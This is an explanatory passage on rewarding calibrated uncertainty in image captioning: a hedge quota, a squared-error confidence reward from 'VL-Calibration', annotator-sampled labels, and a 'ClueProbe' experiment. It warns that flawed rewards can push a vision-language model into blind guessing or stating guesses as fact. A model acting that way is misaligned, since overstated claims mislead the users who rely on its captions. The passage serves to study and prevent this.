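The program counts hedges such as "possibly", "might" and "appears". The quota grows with caption length and is usually one to three hedges for a caption of 150 to 300 words. One hedge above the quota reduces the reward by about 10%, and five above it reduce the reward by about 39%.

The penalty discourages constant hedging, but it doesn't depend on whether a hedge is justified. If eight details in a blurred photograph warrant a "possibly" and the quota is three, a caption that correctly hedges all eight loses 39% of its reward. Hedges within the quota are not penalized, even if they concern something in plain view. The quota should therefore be higher for images in which annotators left many claims open.

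Another approach is to have the model state its confidence as a number and reward it for being right about that. *VL-Calibration* (2026) asks for separate confidence in what the model saw and in its reasoning, then combines them into one value c. One part of the reward is

−(c − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On average, a model does best under this rule by stating its true chance of being correct. For the license plate with an 8 or a B, a model that picks one and states 50% confidence loses 0.25 points each time. If it states 90%, it loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, or 0.41 on average.

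*VL-Calibration* also rewards the model when its stated visual confidence matches a separate estimate of how certain its perception is. It penalizes wrong answers more when visual certainty is low, to discourage blind guessing.

For a claim with no single correct label, a developer could replace *a* with the label of one randomly chosen annotator. If six of ten annotators call a vessel a vase, then the best confidence to state for "vase" is 60%. The model should not present that number to users as the probability that the vessel is "really" a vase.

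Training on hedged examples can also work without a special reward. In the ClueProbe experiment, a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B learned to use "probably" this way. The experiment measured the wording directly, but on questions about short videos rather than on captions.

A developer who has ratings of how well the image supports each claim could extend this to captions by rewarding wording that fits the rating and penalizing overstatement more than excess caution. The ratings should be based on the copy of the image that the model receives. Otherwise, the model could be rewarded for a plain "There is a dog" when its copy shows only a brown patch, which would teach it to state guesses as fact.
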